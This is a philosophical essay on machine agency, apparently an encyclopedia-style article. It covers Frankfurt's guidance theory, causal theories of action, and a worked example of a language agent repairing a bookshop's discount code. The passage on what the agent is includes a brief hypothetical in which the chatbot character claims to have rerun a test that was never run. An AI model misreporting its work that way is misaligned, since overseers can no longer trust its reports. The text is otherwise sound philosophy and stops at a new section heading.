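# Machine agency: can artificial systems guide their own actions?

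## What separates guided action from mere reaction?

Machine agency is the capacity to act, which some engineers and philosophers attribute to artificial systems and others deny they have. To act, in this sense, is to do something rather than undergo it or pass on the effects of some other cause. The topic belongs to the philosophy of action, which developed around the behaviour of healthy adult humans and has only recently turned to infants, animals and machines. Programs such as ChatGPT have made the question more pressing because people now talk with them much as they would with someone who acts.

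A woman raises her arm to greet a friend. A doctor taps the tendon below a man's knee, and his leg kicks. A nurse lifts the arm of a sleeping patient to change a dressing. A limb moves each time, but only the woman does anything with hers. The man's kick comes from his own nerves and muscles, and nobody pushes his leg, yet the kick still happens to him. The verbs we use don't reliably show whether someone is acting. People cough, sneeze and blink, for example, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they are usually passive when they do. The look of a movement can also mislead. The teaching notes *The Problem of Action* describe a person who trips and falls down a flight of stairs, and Buster, who has noticed how much sympathy the fall attracted and expertly throws himself down them too. An onlooker would take both falls for accidents, though Buster's was deliberate.

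The problem of action is the question of what distinguishes what an agent does from what merely happens to it. Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, set it out in *The problem of action* (1988), an essay first published in 1978. His answer was guidance, which means controlling behaviour as it unfolds, with the ability to adjust or stop it in view of a goal. The opposite is reactive behaviour, which a present stimulus triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. Frankfurt proposed guidance to replace a theory that most of his colleagues accepted and many philosophers still accept.

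### The causal answer and the climber

On the causal theory, a movement is an action because of what caused it. Most later discussion starts from the version in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), which collects papers from 1963 onwards. In this version, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, such as a desire, an urge or a moral view, and believes that the action at hand is of that kind. For example, a cook adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve the taste and believes that sage will do it.

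Someone can have both attitudes without acting on them. The cook might want a tastier stew and believe that sage would help, but add it because he thought it was parsley or because somebody joggled his hand. Davidson therefore required that the attitudes cause the action. (Strictly, their onset is the cause, as Di Nucci (2013) explains in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, because Davidson took causes to be events, and a belief is a standing state.) The theory fits the opening examples well, since the woman's wish to greet her friend helps to explain why her arm went up, while nothing the man wants or believes helps to explain the kick. It also needs no mysterious act of will beyond beliefs, desires and movements. For machines, it would specify what the capacity to act requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the theory makes that capacity a matter of having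 the right functional organisation, in which certain mental states would cause the right events in the right way.

Davidson himself found the problem with "the right way". He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slacken and the rope slips. His desire and belief caused his grip to loosen, and they are exactly the pair that would explain letting go deliberately. Yet he never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally.

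An obvious fix is to require that the desire and the belief first cause the climber to want to loosen his hold, and that this want then cause the loosening. Davidson saw that the problem remains, because a fit of nerves could still be how the new want arose or how it led to the loosening. In 1963 he had believed he could describe the right sort of causing without circularity, but a decade later he wrote that he despaired of spelling it out. He still held that reasons are causes, but concluded that nobody could state in full which kind of causing makes an action intentional.

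Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. In the climber's case, the deviation occurs between the mind and the movement. It can also occur between the movement and its result, as when a man shoots at his enemy, misses, and wakes a herd of wild pigs that tramples the enemy to death. Di Nucci argues that both cases trouble us because the person has lost control, of his hands in the first and of the pigs in the second. Defenders of the causal theory have tried to add a control requirement. Mele and Moser, for instance, require the agent to be "suitably guided" by a plan throughout the action. Di Nucci thinks such repairs fail. They still show how important control is, though a causal theorist can reasonably answer that control may itself consist in the continuing influence of beliefs and intentions. Di Nucci partly concedes this, accepting that our sense that control matters does not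 prove that a theory needs a separate condition for it.

### Frankfurt's account of guidance

Frankfurt thought that causal theories wrongly explain action by what came before the movement. In his view, even if every action has causes, no particular kind of history is part of what makes it an action. He held that a person is in touch with her movements while she is making them, in a way she is not when they merely happen to her. A theory confined to earlier causes leaves open that she might lose all connection with her body at the moment the action begins. The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* make the good reply that an intention can persist after the movement starts. A Channel swimmer's intention sustains her swimming for hours, and if she gave it up she would climb into the boat. The notes also question whether Davidson held the purely historical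 view that Frankfurt attacked. The dispute is therefore narrower than Frankfurt made it sound, and his lasting contribution is his positive account of action.

Harry Frankfurt's account of action begins with purposive movement, a broader category than action. On his definition, behaviour is purposive when its course is open to adjustments that compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it, and when whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. For example, a cyclist pushed to the left by a gust leans right to hold her line. The gust explains the drift, but an explanation of the lean has to mention the cyclist. A leaf blown off a path may also return to its course if an eddy of the same wind blows it back, but the wind fully explains the return, and nothing in the leaf was set to correct its course.

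A movement can serve a purpose without being an action. When the light fades, a person's pupils dilate, and a mechanism regulates how far. The movement is useful and adjusts to conditions, but it is not something the person does. Frankfurt's explanation was that the mechanism guides the movement, and the person cannot be identified with that mechanism. When she reaches for a lamp, by contrast, she guides the movement herself.

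Frankfurt denied that a mechanism is "hers" only if the agent operates it, as a driver operates a car. When we reach for something, the activity of the processes that keep the hand on course is our guidance of the hand. We do not normally guide those processes as well. This avoids a regress, because if guiding were one more thing the agent did, it would be an action and would itself need guiding.

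Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is content with its speed and direction, so he does not intervene. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so "more or less effectively". If the driver of a second car on the same slope had fainted, a film of the two descents would show no difference as long as the road stayed clear. But if a child ran into the road, only the first driver would be able to respond.

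So guidance depends partly on what the agent would do if things went differently. Frankfurt's condition requires the agent to be both prepared and able to intervene. A driver whose brakes and steering have failed may be prepared to intervene but unable to, while one who no longer cares where the car goes may have working brakes but not be prepared to use them. Readiness is still a fact about the present, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Di Nucci suggests understanding the agent's ability to intervene as a disposition of this kind, which he takes to be compatible with determinism and to require no special freedom of the will. Observers therefore can't establish guidance by watching one undisturbed run of behaviour. They have to interfere, or change what the outcome is worth, and see what follows. In devaluation tests, for example, experimenters make the outcome of a learned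 action worthless and observe whether the action stops.

Frankfurt's last example takes the account beyond human beings. A spider walks along the ground. Later its legs go through similar movements because a boy has tied strings to them and is pulling. In the walk the spider moves its legs; on the strings its legs merely move. The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* turn this into an argument against the causal theory:

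1. Spiders' lives contain a contrast between actions and mere happenings.
2. The contrast in human lives is the same one.
3. Spiders do not have intentions or deliberate about what to do.
4. So intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders (from 1 and 3).
5. So intention cannot explain it in humans either (from 2 and 4).

The argument depends most on its second premise. A causal theorist can grant that spiders act but deny that they act in the way humans do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this more modest position, on which the causal theory covers intentional agency and leaves room for more basic kinds. Others would reject the third premise and credit spiders with simple states that function as goals. How much of a mind the most primitive agents need is a separate dispute. Still, the example makes it hard to believe that only a creature that can give reasons can be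 active at all.

The example of the boy and his strings also shows a gap in Frankfurt's definition of purposive movement. Suppose the boy corrects for every pebble so skilfully that the legs never miss a step. He makes all the adjustments the definition requires, but the spider still isn't walking. The ability to adjust is therefore not enough, because the control also has to belong to the right thing. Frankfurt said little about what makes it do so, and later writers have tried to explain this, some with feedback theories of control and others with psychology. In *Guidance of Visual Attention*, for example, Buehler draws on empirical research to explain when an individual, such as a macaque searching bushes for food, guides a process. Others have used Frankfurt's idea to explain passive, automatic and habitual actions, which fit the causal theory badly. A critical review, *The Guidance Theory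 of Action* (2021), finds the existing versions of the theory problematic and recommends another of Frankfurt's ideas, that actions and mere movements differ in themselves.

### Why agenthood comes first for machines

Frankfurt could ask which of their movements people guide because nobody doubts that people guide some of their movements. We cannot assume the same of machines. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong (2025) separates two questions that philosophers had usually treated as one. The problem of action is the question of when a system's behaviour is an exercise of its agency and when it merely happens to the system. The problem of agenthood is the question of whether the system can act at all. If it cannot, none of its behaviour is action, and the problem of action does not arise.

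Wong observes that philosophers rarely raised the question of agenthood because their standard case was the healthy adult human. The question becomes urgent with infants, with animals distant from us, and above all with artificial systems. It is easy to miss because a system's normal working can look like action when contrasted with a malfunction. In one of Wong's examples, a program may produce an output as a result of learning or because of a glitch in a circuit, which resembles the difference between raising one's arm and having it jerked by a magnetic pulse to the brain. A washing machine can similarly complete its rinse cycle or leak, but few people would say that it has therefore done something when it completes the cycle. Any artefact with a purpose can work normally or malfunction, so this contrast does not show that the normal working is active.

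The order of the questions is less strict than this may suggest. As Wong also says, nobody can decide whether a system is an agent without some idea of what its actions would be, at least in its core behaviour. In practice an investigator has to move between the two questions, first picking out the behaviour that looks most like guided action, then asking what produces and corrects it, and finally asking whether that control amounts to action by the system.

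### What engineers mean by an agent

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" for decades without waiting for an answer. The chapter *Intelligent Agents*, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook of artificial intelligence, defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A program qualifies if it receives keystrokes and writes files. Mathematically, they describe an agent's behaviour by a function

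*f* : *P*\* → *A*

where *P*\* is the set of possible histories of input and *A* the set of available outputs. Any system with inputs and outputs has such a function. The lecture slides of Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, adapted from the textbook, list thermostats beside humans and robots. *Agents*, a section of another textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, goes further and includes the wind, gravity and a lamp, then sets apart "purposive" agents, which have preferences, and adds that whether to treat something as purposive is a modelling assumption.

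Purely reactive programs are thus agents under the engineers' definition. Russell and Norvig's simplest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, *A* and *B*. Its program has three rules: if the current square is dirty, suck; otherwise, if in *A*, go right; if in *B*, go left. Each action depends only on the current square. The machine keeps no record of the past, so it cannot register that both squares are clean and keeps moving between them indefinitely.

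Wong complains that Russell and Norvig assume, without defending it, that artificial systems are agents. The complaint is fair insofar as a reader who learns that a program is an agent may conclude that it does things as people do. It is less convincing as a criticism of the definition. In an earlier edition than the one Wong cites, Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems, not a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. They remark that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. The engineering and philosophical definitions answer different questions, so it is a mistake to settle the philosophical question by appeal to the engineering definition.

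The engineering distinction between an agent's function and its program is still useful for the philosophical question. The function specifies which output follows each history of inputs, and the program produces those outputs. Very different programs can share a function. In principle an engineer could replace any program with a table listing the right output for every possible history, though Russell and Norvig estimate that the table for chess alone would need at least 10<sup>150</sup> entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. They write that specifying the function says more or less everything about the agent. On Frankfurt's account, it leaves out something important. The function includes what the system would do under every disturbance of its inputs, which is a good part of guidance, but it doesn't include where the corrections come from, and the example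 of the skilful boy with the strings showed that this matters.

The chapter's other designs add internal structure. A model-based agent keeps track of parts of the world that it cannot currently sense. A goal-based agent also has a goal, and predicts what each available action would lead to. For example, two driverless taxis could pass the same spot on the same road, one heading home and the other to the airport. Their surroundings are the same, so the destination must be a state of each taxi's program. Such a state is a representation, which means that it stands for something and can be inaccurate.

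Two insects in the same chapter show that correction can be present in one respect and absent in another. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the way there, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. The sphex wasp does somewhat better. It drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes in to check before pulling the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and it will repeat this dozens of times. Each drag corrects for a disturbance, as Frankfurt's definition requires, but the wasp never changes the routine that the drag belongs to. The question of whether a system guides its behaviour should therefore specify which behaviour, and against which changes.

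### From thermostats to language agents

Five kinds of system recur in the debate about machines.

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. If someone opens a window, the heating compensates, and whatever explains why the window is open does not explain the compensation. This makes the behaviour purposive by Frankfurt's definition. It also raises the question of agenthood in its simplest form, which is whether there is an agent here that could guide the behaviour or only a mechanism like the one that widens a pupil.

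A reinforcement learner is a program that improves by trial and error. It produces an output, such as a move in a game, and receives a numerical reward. A training procedure then changes the program so that outputs followed by high reward become more likely. Some learners store a value for each action in each situation and pick the action with the highest value. Others learn how their surroundings respond and predict what an action would lead to before taking it. Both types can play a game identically as long as the game stays the same.

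A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units with adjustable connections, that engineers train to predict text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A surrounding program picks one token, adds it to the passage and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers usually train the network further, on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, so that it follows instructions and solves tasks. In ordinary use its connections stay fixed, and it can use earlier parts of a conversation only if they are in the text it receives.

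A chatbot character is the figure who seems to be speaking when a person talks with a language model, typically a helpful assistant with a name, a manner and professed opinions. The character is distinct from the network, which can produce the lines of an assistant, a pirate and a hostile interviewer, much as one novelist writes many people. When a chatbot says it has decided to stop, the statement belongs to the character, and it remains to be shown that any process in the network corresponds to a decision.

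A language agent is a language model that runs in a loop with memory and tools. If someone asks it to repair a faulty program, the model writes a command, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result, such as an error message, to the text the model receives next. The model then uses that result to write another command. A notes file can preserve information too old to fit in that text. The important difference from a bare model is that the outputs now affect what comes back as input. An edit that breaks something produces a new error, which the next command can address, or the model may keep repeating the same failing command, like the wasp with its caterpillar.

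## What makes the control belong to the system itself?

The boy with the strings may correct the spider's steps well, but the corrections are his, not the spider's. Frankfurt held that a theory of action has to explain what guided behaviour is, and when the guidance comes from the agent rather than from some local process inside the agent, such as the mechanism that widens the pupils. In *Agential capacities*, Buehler (2022) divides what he calls the problem of guidance in the same way. He asks how a person's activities come to be flexibly coordinated towards a goal, and why that coordination counts as the person's own.

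In one of Buehler's examples, a barista leans to his right, moves his hand past the coffee machine and grasps a large mug. His torso bends before his arm extends. He combines what he sees with his sense of where his arm is, and if the mug slides off the shelf, he changes the path of his hand. Buehler treats coordinating movements, integrating information and compensating for interference as marks of guidance. They are typical of clear cases, but he doesn't offer them as a definition, so a system could show all of them and still not guide anything.

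Machines can show them too. Suppose a bookshop's ordering program should take 10 per cent off any order of three books. A test orders three books at £10 each and checks that the total is £27, but the program returns £30. The owner asks a language agent to repair the program without changing the test. The language model writes a command to search the files for "discount", and the surrounding software runs the command and returns the results. The model then writes an edit to the function that computes totals, and a command to rerun the test. This time the total is £29, because the edit took 10 per cent off only one book. The model writes another edit, the total comes to £27, and the loop ends.

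The agent's steps came in a workable order, drew on the test, the files and the owner's request, and changed when a result was wrong, so it is fairly clear how they came to serve the goal. It is much less clear whether the control was the agent's own or merely happened inside a machine that somebody had set up.

### Feedback and the thermostat

Many causal theorists concluded from Davidson's example of a climber whose grip loosened out of nerves that an intention must do more than start a movement. In their most influential revision of the theory, the intention continues to guide the action until it ends. Buehler illustrates this with a pianist who intends to play the opening bars of a sonata. A feedback mechanism turns the content of her intention into instructions for her motor system, which computes the commands that move her hands. The mechanism also receives information about how her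 hands are moving and compares it with what she intends. If they differ, it starts a correction, and if they match, it may signal that the action is complete.

Buehler grants that this is a promising sketch of how the coordination comes about, though he adds that nobody has worked out the details. He objects that it doesn't explain why the coordination belongs to the pianist. Thermostats and the hormone system also have feedback mechanisms. The pancreas releases more insulin when blood sugar rises and less when it falls, but this regulation is not something the person does.

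The objection applies even when an intention is present, so it isn't enough for a causal theorist to reply that a thermostat has none. Suppose a woman wants her bedroom at 18 degrees and sets the thermostat accordingly. At three in the morning, while she sleeps, the room falls below that temperature and the thermostat turns on the boiler. She may be responsible for the warmth, but she isn't guiding the boiler at that moment as she guided her hand on the dial. Some feedback mechanisms would therefore carry out a person's intention without the person guiding what they do, and the theory needs to explain which ones. The philosopher John Bishop added that the mechanism must connect with the person's "central" states, but Buehler complains that Bishop never specified what makes a state central.

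Bishop also discussed cases in which the feedback runs through somebody else's brain. The bookshop repair would become one if the owner read every error message herself and typed in what to change next. The corrections would then pass through her, and it would be natural to say that she had repaired the program and used the model as a tool.

Other causal theorists have looked for a mental state that could play the agent's role. David Velleman proposed a desire to act in accordance with reasons. Buehler (2023), in *Explicating agency*, thinks this makes human action too intellectual, since people often act without reflecting on their reasons. He also objects that this desire is one more cause before the action, when the problem was to explain the agent's role during the action.

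### Powers to act

Primitivists start from the agent instead. They hold that people have basic powers to act, and that an action is the exercise of such a power. Some primitivists, including Helen Steward, posit a general capacity to act, while Jennifer Hornsby posits specific ones for walking, reaching and so on. On this view, when the pianist plays a chord, she exercises her power to play chords. Primitivists don't need to explain further what makes the exercise hers, because they attribute the power to her from the start.

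Buehler objects that the theory merely stipulates the agent's role. It gives no way to decide whether people have one general capacity or many, or what would count as evidence that someone lacks one. It also doesn't explain how exercising the power relates to the processes psychologists study. When a pianist plays, for example, her visual system processes the position of the keys, her motor system computes the path of her arm, and her vestibular system keeps her balanced. Some primitivists deny that anyone could explain how the power relates to such processes.

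A primitivist could answer that explanations have to stop somewhere. This answer is at least tolerable for people, because we already know that they can act, but it leaves nothing to investigate about the repair agent. If one person credits the system with a basic power to repair programs and another denies it, the theory specifies no observation that would settle the matter.

*On Action and Integration* (Bianchi, 2025) examines and revises John Hyman's much less demanding notion of a power to act, on which to act is simply to cause a change. Cyanide acts when it poisons someone, and artefacts can act too. The repair agent would then clearly act, since it changes a file, but so would the computer's cooling fan. This leaves the question of which changes belong to the whole and which only to a part. For human beings, Hyman's answer is that an action belongs to the whole person when her cognitive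 and motor systems work together to produce it, as in walking but not in a heartbeat.

Bianchi objects that this excludes mental arithmetic, which doesn't need the motor system. It also wrongly includes fear at the sight of a snake, which involves both thought and bodily readiness but is something the person undergoes rather than brings about. Bianchi concludes that Hyman was right to look for integration but has to specify what kind. To do so, Bianchi draws on the psychological research that Buehler uses.

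### Buehler's executive system

The executive system is a set of psychological processes that control other processes, such as perception, memory and movement, in light of what a person is trying to do. Buehler argues that it constitutes the capacity to guide, and lists four functions. Switching activates the memories and abilities that a task requires. Maintenance keeps relevant information, including the goal, active in working memory during the task. Resource allocation strengthens the processes that help, and inhibition suppresses distractions and habitual responses that would interfere.

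His case study is the shifting of visual attention, a very small action that psychologists understand unusually well. Attention can move actively, as when a birder searches the treetops for a robin, or passively, as when a sudden flash captures it. According to all the major theories, both kinds of shift depend on a priority map, a representation that gives each place in the scene a value. Attention goes to the place with the highest value.

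Two systems contribute to the map. One reacts to whatever stands out, within about 120 milliseconds and largely regardless of the person's aims. The other responds to her aims and expectations and takes about 300 milliseconds. Buehler argues that the two interact too much for us to say that a person guides her attention whenever the slower system moves it. Suppose she is searching for a green diamond in a display of green circles that also contains one red diamond. The red shape raises the priority of its own location, and her eyes often begin to curve towards it before some other process suppresses its influence. She is still guiding the search, although the fast system has interfered with it. The slower system doesn't always help her either. After she has searched for green diamonds many times, they keep attracting her attention when she switches to looking for a red circle. Objects that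 she associates with a reward can attract her attention weeks later without her knowledge.

On Buehler's account, guided shifts differ from others in that the executive system regulates the map. In the birder's case, switching helps put an image of a robin into working memory, and maintenance keeps it there. If she also has a yellow warbler in mind, yellow flowers will tend to draw her eyes. Resource allocation can then strengthen the image of the robin, or inhibition can weaken the influence of the flowers.

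So far this is only a correlation. To show that the executive functions are components of the capacity, Buehler uses mutual manipulability, a criterion from the philosophy of science. If something is a component of a capacity, exercising the capacity should change what the component does, and interfering with the component should change how the capacity works. Both hold for the executive functions. When people search for a green diamond, their brain activity shows signals that researchers link to working memory and to the suppression of distractors. When people have to count backwards during a search, they are slower and make more errors. Buehler doesn't count ordinary vision as part of the capacity to guide, even though damage to the early visual cortex would also spoil many searches. He argues that such damage would affect passive seeing as well, and that a person can shift attention to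 a remembered location without relying on what she currently sees.

Buehler argues that control by the executive system is control by the person because it has two features that commonly mark what belongs to a whole individual. The first is a connection with the person's beliefs, desires and intentions. If the birder comes to believe that the robin is lower down, she will search differently, and if she loses interest she will walk away. The second is coordination across the person's parts, an idea Buehler takes partly from Tyler Burge's work on whole-organism behaviour. The executive system is the only known psychological structure that coordinates them this widely in light of the person's own goals.

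One might worry that a sub-system, rather than the person, is now doing the work. Buehler replies that the executive system is only one of the person's capacities, since she also needs memory, perception and much else to act. Zachary Irving objects instead that skilled people can guide attention without executive control, as when an experienced fisher's attention goes effortlessly to reeds and ripples. In Buehler's view this is visual search like the birder's, and the brain research Irving cites is about mind-wandering, not skill.

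Buehler's evidence concerns human shifts of visual attention, although he expects the account to work for other human actions. He allows that other organisms may guide their activities without an executive system. Bianchi goes further and makes integration by the executive system the criterion for attributing any action to a whole human being. He would apply this criterion to other complex agents that have an executive system or something that functions like one, and he cites evidence that crocodilians and some birds have such an analogue. The criterion excludes plants because photosynthesis takes place in individual cells with no central system coordinating them.

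Neither argument transfers directly to machines. Buehler begins with cases we already know how to sort, such as the birder's search and the startled glance, and investigates what differs between them. He writes that it is a brute empirical fact that this mechanism amounts to the agent's guidance. Nobody can begin that way with a machine, because the dispute is about whether a machine ever guides anything. If we found all four functions in a machine, we would know that it had the kind of control that makes up guidance in people, but we would still need a reason to call that control its own.

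### Executive functions in the repair agent

In the bookshop example, the goal is in the text that the network receives. The owner's request comes at the beginning, and the software supplies it again at every step, so the words "without changing the test" can influence each edit. On a long job, the text may become longer than the network can take in. Some systems then have the model write a summary, and the software discards the rest. If the summary omits the ban on changing the test, the agent continues with a different goal. Human working memory is also limited, to around four items, and the executive system selects what to keep based on the task. In the repair agent, a fixed rule in the software determines when to cut the text, and the network's output determines what to keep.

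The network does most of the integration. When it computes the next token, it can use the request, the code and the latest error together, along with what it learned in training about how such programs fail. The same computation also determines when the system moves from searching to editing to testing, unless engineers have written those stages into the surrounding software.

Suppression is harder to locate. If every test run also prints a warning that the shop's payment library is out of date, an agent that keeps to its task will go on editing the discount function, whereas one that gets distracted may start upgrading the library. The usual design has no separate component for ignoring such distractions. The warning's effect depends on how the network processes the text, and only a study of the network's internal activity could establish whether anything there works like inhibition. The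 software may also have a filter that blocks dangerous commands, such as deleting the order records. But the filter blocks the same commands whatever the task, whereas executive inhibition depends on the current goal.

Correction depends on the whole loop, in which the test software compares the total with the expected £27, the surrounding program returns the result, and the network produces a new edit. The comparison is no more sophisticated than a thermostat's, but the response is, because the next edit can depend on how the result was wrong. A total of £29 suggests that the discount reached only one book, while £33 suggests that the program added 10 per cent instead of subtracting it. A script that tried a list of stock edits until the test passed would also have feedback, but it would respond to both errors in the same way.

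When the repair goes well, scattered parts of the system together perform most of the work of the executive functions. Being scattered shouldn't by itself disqualify them, since the human executive system is also a collection of interacting functions, and Buehler warns against reading too much into the word "system". The important difference is that the human functions all belong to one organism, whose boundaries we knew long before anyone studied its working memory, whereas we have not yet settled what whole the repair agent's parts belong to.

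### Which thing would be the agent?

When the owner tells a colleague that "it" fixed the program, "it" could mean the trained network, the character the network presents, the single conversation, or the whole system with its memory and tools. Chalmers raises the same problem about conversations in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists Chalmers's candidates as the model, an instance of it on particular hardware, a virtual instance, and a conversational thread.

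The case for the network is that it is the source of the agent's abilities, since a poor network in the same loop would never find the fault. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend an especially generous view, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from observations of what ChatGPT does and infer the rest of its mind from assumptions about how mental states are connected. For example, if it answers a question, it presumably understood the question and believes the answer. Critics will dispute the starting point, because describing an output as an answer may already assume a mind. Even someone who accepts the argument has to decide what "ChatGPT" refers to, since the product includes much besides a network.

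The network alone is a poor candidate for what guides the repair. Its connections stay fixed throughout, so they hold no record that the first edit failed. The same network may also be serving thousands of other people with different goals at that moment. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) consider language models separately from the extensions that turn them into agent-like systems, and conclude that the model itself doesn't meet the conditions for autonomous agency. A particular computer is a poor candidate too, because an operator can move a conversation to another machine between steps, and one machine can process many conversations at once.

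The owner may well mean the character, the helpful assistant who wrote "I've found the problem". The character can keep the same manner and apparent opinions when the hardware changes, and people successfully predict what it will write by asking what it would want or believe. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, argues that disembodied, mind-like entities now deserve serious philosophical treatment, and recalls Aquinas's detailed study of angels. But he asks whether any defensible conception of consciousness could fit such entities, and a yes would not show that they control anything.

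The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* answers the objection that the assistant is a fiction, like Frodo. It argues that Frodo has no effect on readers, because Tolkien's story is what moves them, whereas a language model affects us by responding to our particular words. This is a good reason to think that we are dealing with something real, but it doesn't show that the real thing is the character. If the owner asked for replies in the style of a pirate, the edits to the discount function might stay exactly the same. The character might also say it had rerun the test when no such command had been sent. If changing the character from careful to careless did alter the edits, there would be more reason to think it was the character, although "careful" might then just be a name for one way the network runs.

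Chalmers himself favours the conversation. He thinks we talk to virtual entities that exist through a conversation and its memory, not to abstract models or pieces of hardware. He draws a parallel with *Severance*, a television series in which office workers have separate memories for work and home. According to the forum post, he also compares these entities to an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on hardware around the world but is used by the customer as a single cart. He describes them as at least quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, terms that leave open whether the beliefs and desires are genuine.

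This suits the repair well. The thread contains the owner's request, the failed edit and any plan the model has written. If the operator moves the thread to another machine, the repair can continue. If he deletes it, the network retains no trace of the bookshop. But a stored conversation does nothing by itself, so the candidate has to be the network running on that conversation. Substituting a newer network halfway through also creates a problem, because the memory continues but the abilities and habits that produce the corrections may be quite different. Congdon also complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these exchanges and leaves out phenomenology, roughly what the exchange is like to experience. That may be a fair criticism of an account of whom we are talking to, but the mechanics are the right place to start for the narrower question of what controls the edits.

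The whole system has the advantage that it alone contains the complete loop. Hyman offers the comparison of a university, which can award degrees although none of its offices, examination boards or professors can do so separately. Similarly, the network cannot run a test and the test software cannot write an edit, but together they can repair a program. Bianchi adds that in some organisations one part, such as a board of directors, has a special role in coordinating the others, and the network might have that role here. He also notes that a self-managed company may have no such part, so its actions would need a different account, if it is an agent at all.

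It is hard to say where the system ends, because the loop also passes through the bookshop's files and, if the owner approves each edit, through the owner. It seems wrong to include everything a correction depends on. A carpenter needs a tape measure to find out that a shelf is too long, but the tape is not part of the carpenter. The test software likewise looks like a tool. The most plausible candidate for the system is then the network running on this one thread, together with whatever memory carries the goal and the results forward. This is the smallest unit that both has the goal and can change its next step in response to what went wrong. Even if it is the best candidate, it may not be an agent.

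### When goals undermine one another

Having a goal and correcting errors may not be enough for agency. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that an agent's goals should also have a certain coherence, and that accounts of agency in AI have neglected this requirement.

His argument depends on a distinction between outcome-directedness and goal-directedness. A system is outcome-directed if its behaviour tends to bring about a certain result, whatever happens inside it. It is goal-directed only if the behaviour is produced by an internal representation of the goal and of how to reach it. The repair agent is outcome-directed if the programs it works on tend to end up passing their tests, but it is also goal-directed only if such a representation produces its edits. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*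 makes a similar distinction between the mere appearance of goals and mechanisms that store and stabilise information about them, and proposes to tell the two apart by intervening on the system.

Theories that attribute goals purely on the basis of behaviour already require coherence. If a system repeatedly fixed the discount and broke it again, the goal of a working discount would not explain its behaviour, so there would be no reason to attribute that goal to it. Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, includes this requirement. Theories that appeal to real internal representations do not by themselves require coherence, because a system could represent two goals accurately, calculate the best means to each, and still use one output to undo what it had achieved with another.

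In an April 2026 summary, Shea used the example of a guest at a buffet to explain why this matters for agency. The guest wants food, but he also wants his friends to think well of him, so he doesn't gorge himself. He needs to weigh the two desires against each other in a fairly stable way. If he sacrificed his reputation for food at one moment and food for his reputation shortly afterwards, he would do badly at both, however cleverly he pursued each goal in the moment. Shea accepts that people are often incoherent, but he claims that agents characteristically have mechanisms that limit the damage, and that systems need these mechanisms more as their ways of choosing and controlling their behaviour become more complex. He treats the sophistication of such mechanisms as a dimension along which systems can be more or less agentive.

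Existing accounts of agency rarely mention coherence. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung characterises systems by their goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on their surroundings, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons. Good long-term planning probably requires some coherence, and Shea grants that more sophisticated goal-directed mechanisms promote it. Coherence is still worth assessing separately, because a system might plan each task well but have no settled way of handling conflicts between tasks.

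The bookshop repair can easily produce such a conflict. Suppose another test checks refunds, which use the same function as orders. The edit that fixed the discount now also takes 10 per cent off refunds, so a customer who paid £10 for a single book gets back only £9. The agent removes the discount from the function, which fixes the refund but breaks the discount on orders. It then restores the discount, and the refund test fails again. Each edit corrects a real error, but the agent makes no progress, like the sphex wasp that keeps dragging its prey back to the burrow.

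Shea tells engineers to aim for consistency through a system's architecture or its training, and either could help here. The software could run every test after each edit and reject any edit that broke a test that used to pass. The agent could record why an earlier attempt failed. Training could make the network more likely to look for a solution that satisfies both tests, such as separate functions for orders and refunds.

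Shea's requirement gives another reason to doubt that the bare network is the agent. The network helps to add a discount in one conversation and to remove one in another, without weighing these aims against each other in either. A defender could reply that it has a single higher goal of doing what each user asks, just as a locksmith fits locks for one customer and opens them for another. But a locksmith can remember both customers and decline a job that would betray one of them, whereas a network running one conversation ordinarily has no access to the other.

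The character is a somewhat better candidate. Developers may train a model to keep the same priorities in every conversation, for instance to protect customers' records even when deleting them would finish a task sooner. That would give the character a stable way of weighing one goal against another. But these priorities have to appear in the commands the system issues, not only in the values the character professes.

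A record of earlier attempts makes it possible for a thread to act coherently, because the failed refund edit can influence the next one. Two threads working on the same files may still undo each other's changes. If different people started them for different purposes, the conflict is like one between two colleagues with different goals. If one system started both as parts of a single repair, the conflict looks like incoherence within that system, and a mechanism that reconciled the threads would strengthen the case for treating the system as one agent. The boundary of the agent may therefore depend partly on where its goals are weighed against one another, and it could shift when engineers connect threads that used to run separately.

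Such a mechanism does not show that the control belongs to the system. A rule that rejects any edit that breaks a test is a simple feedback device, so it raises the thermostat objection again. The owner could also decide for herself each time whether the discount or the refund matters more. The repair might then be coherent, but its unity of purpose would come from her.

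## Does guiding one's actions require a mind?

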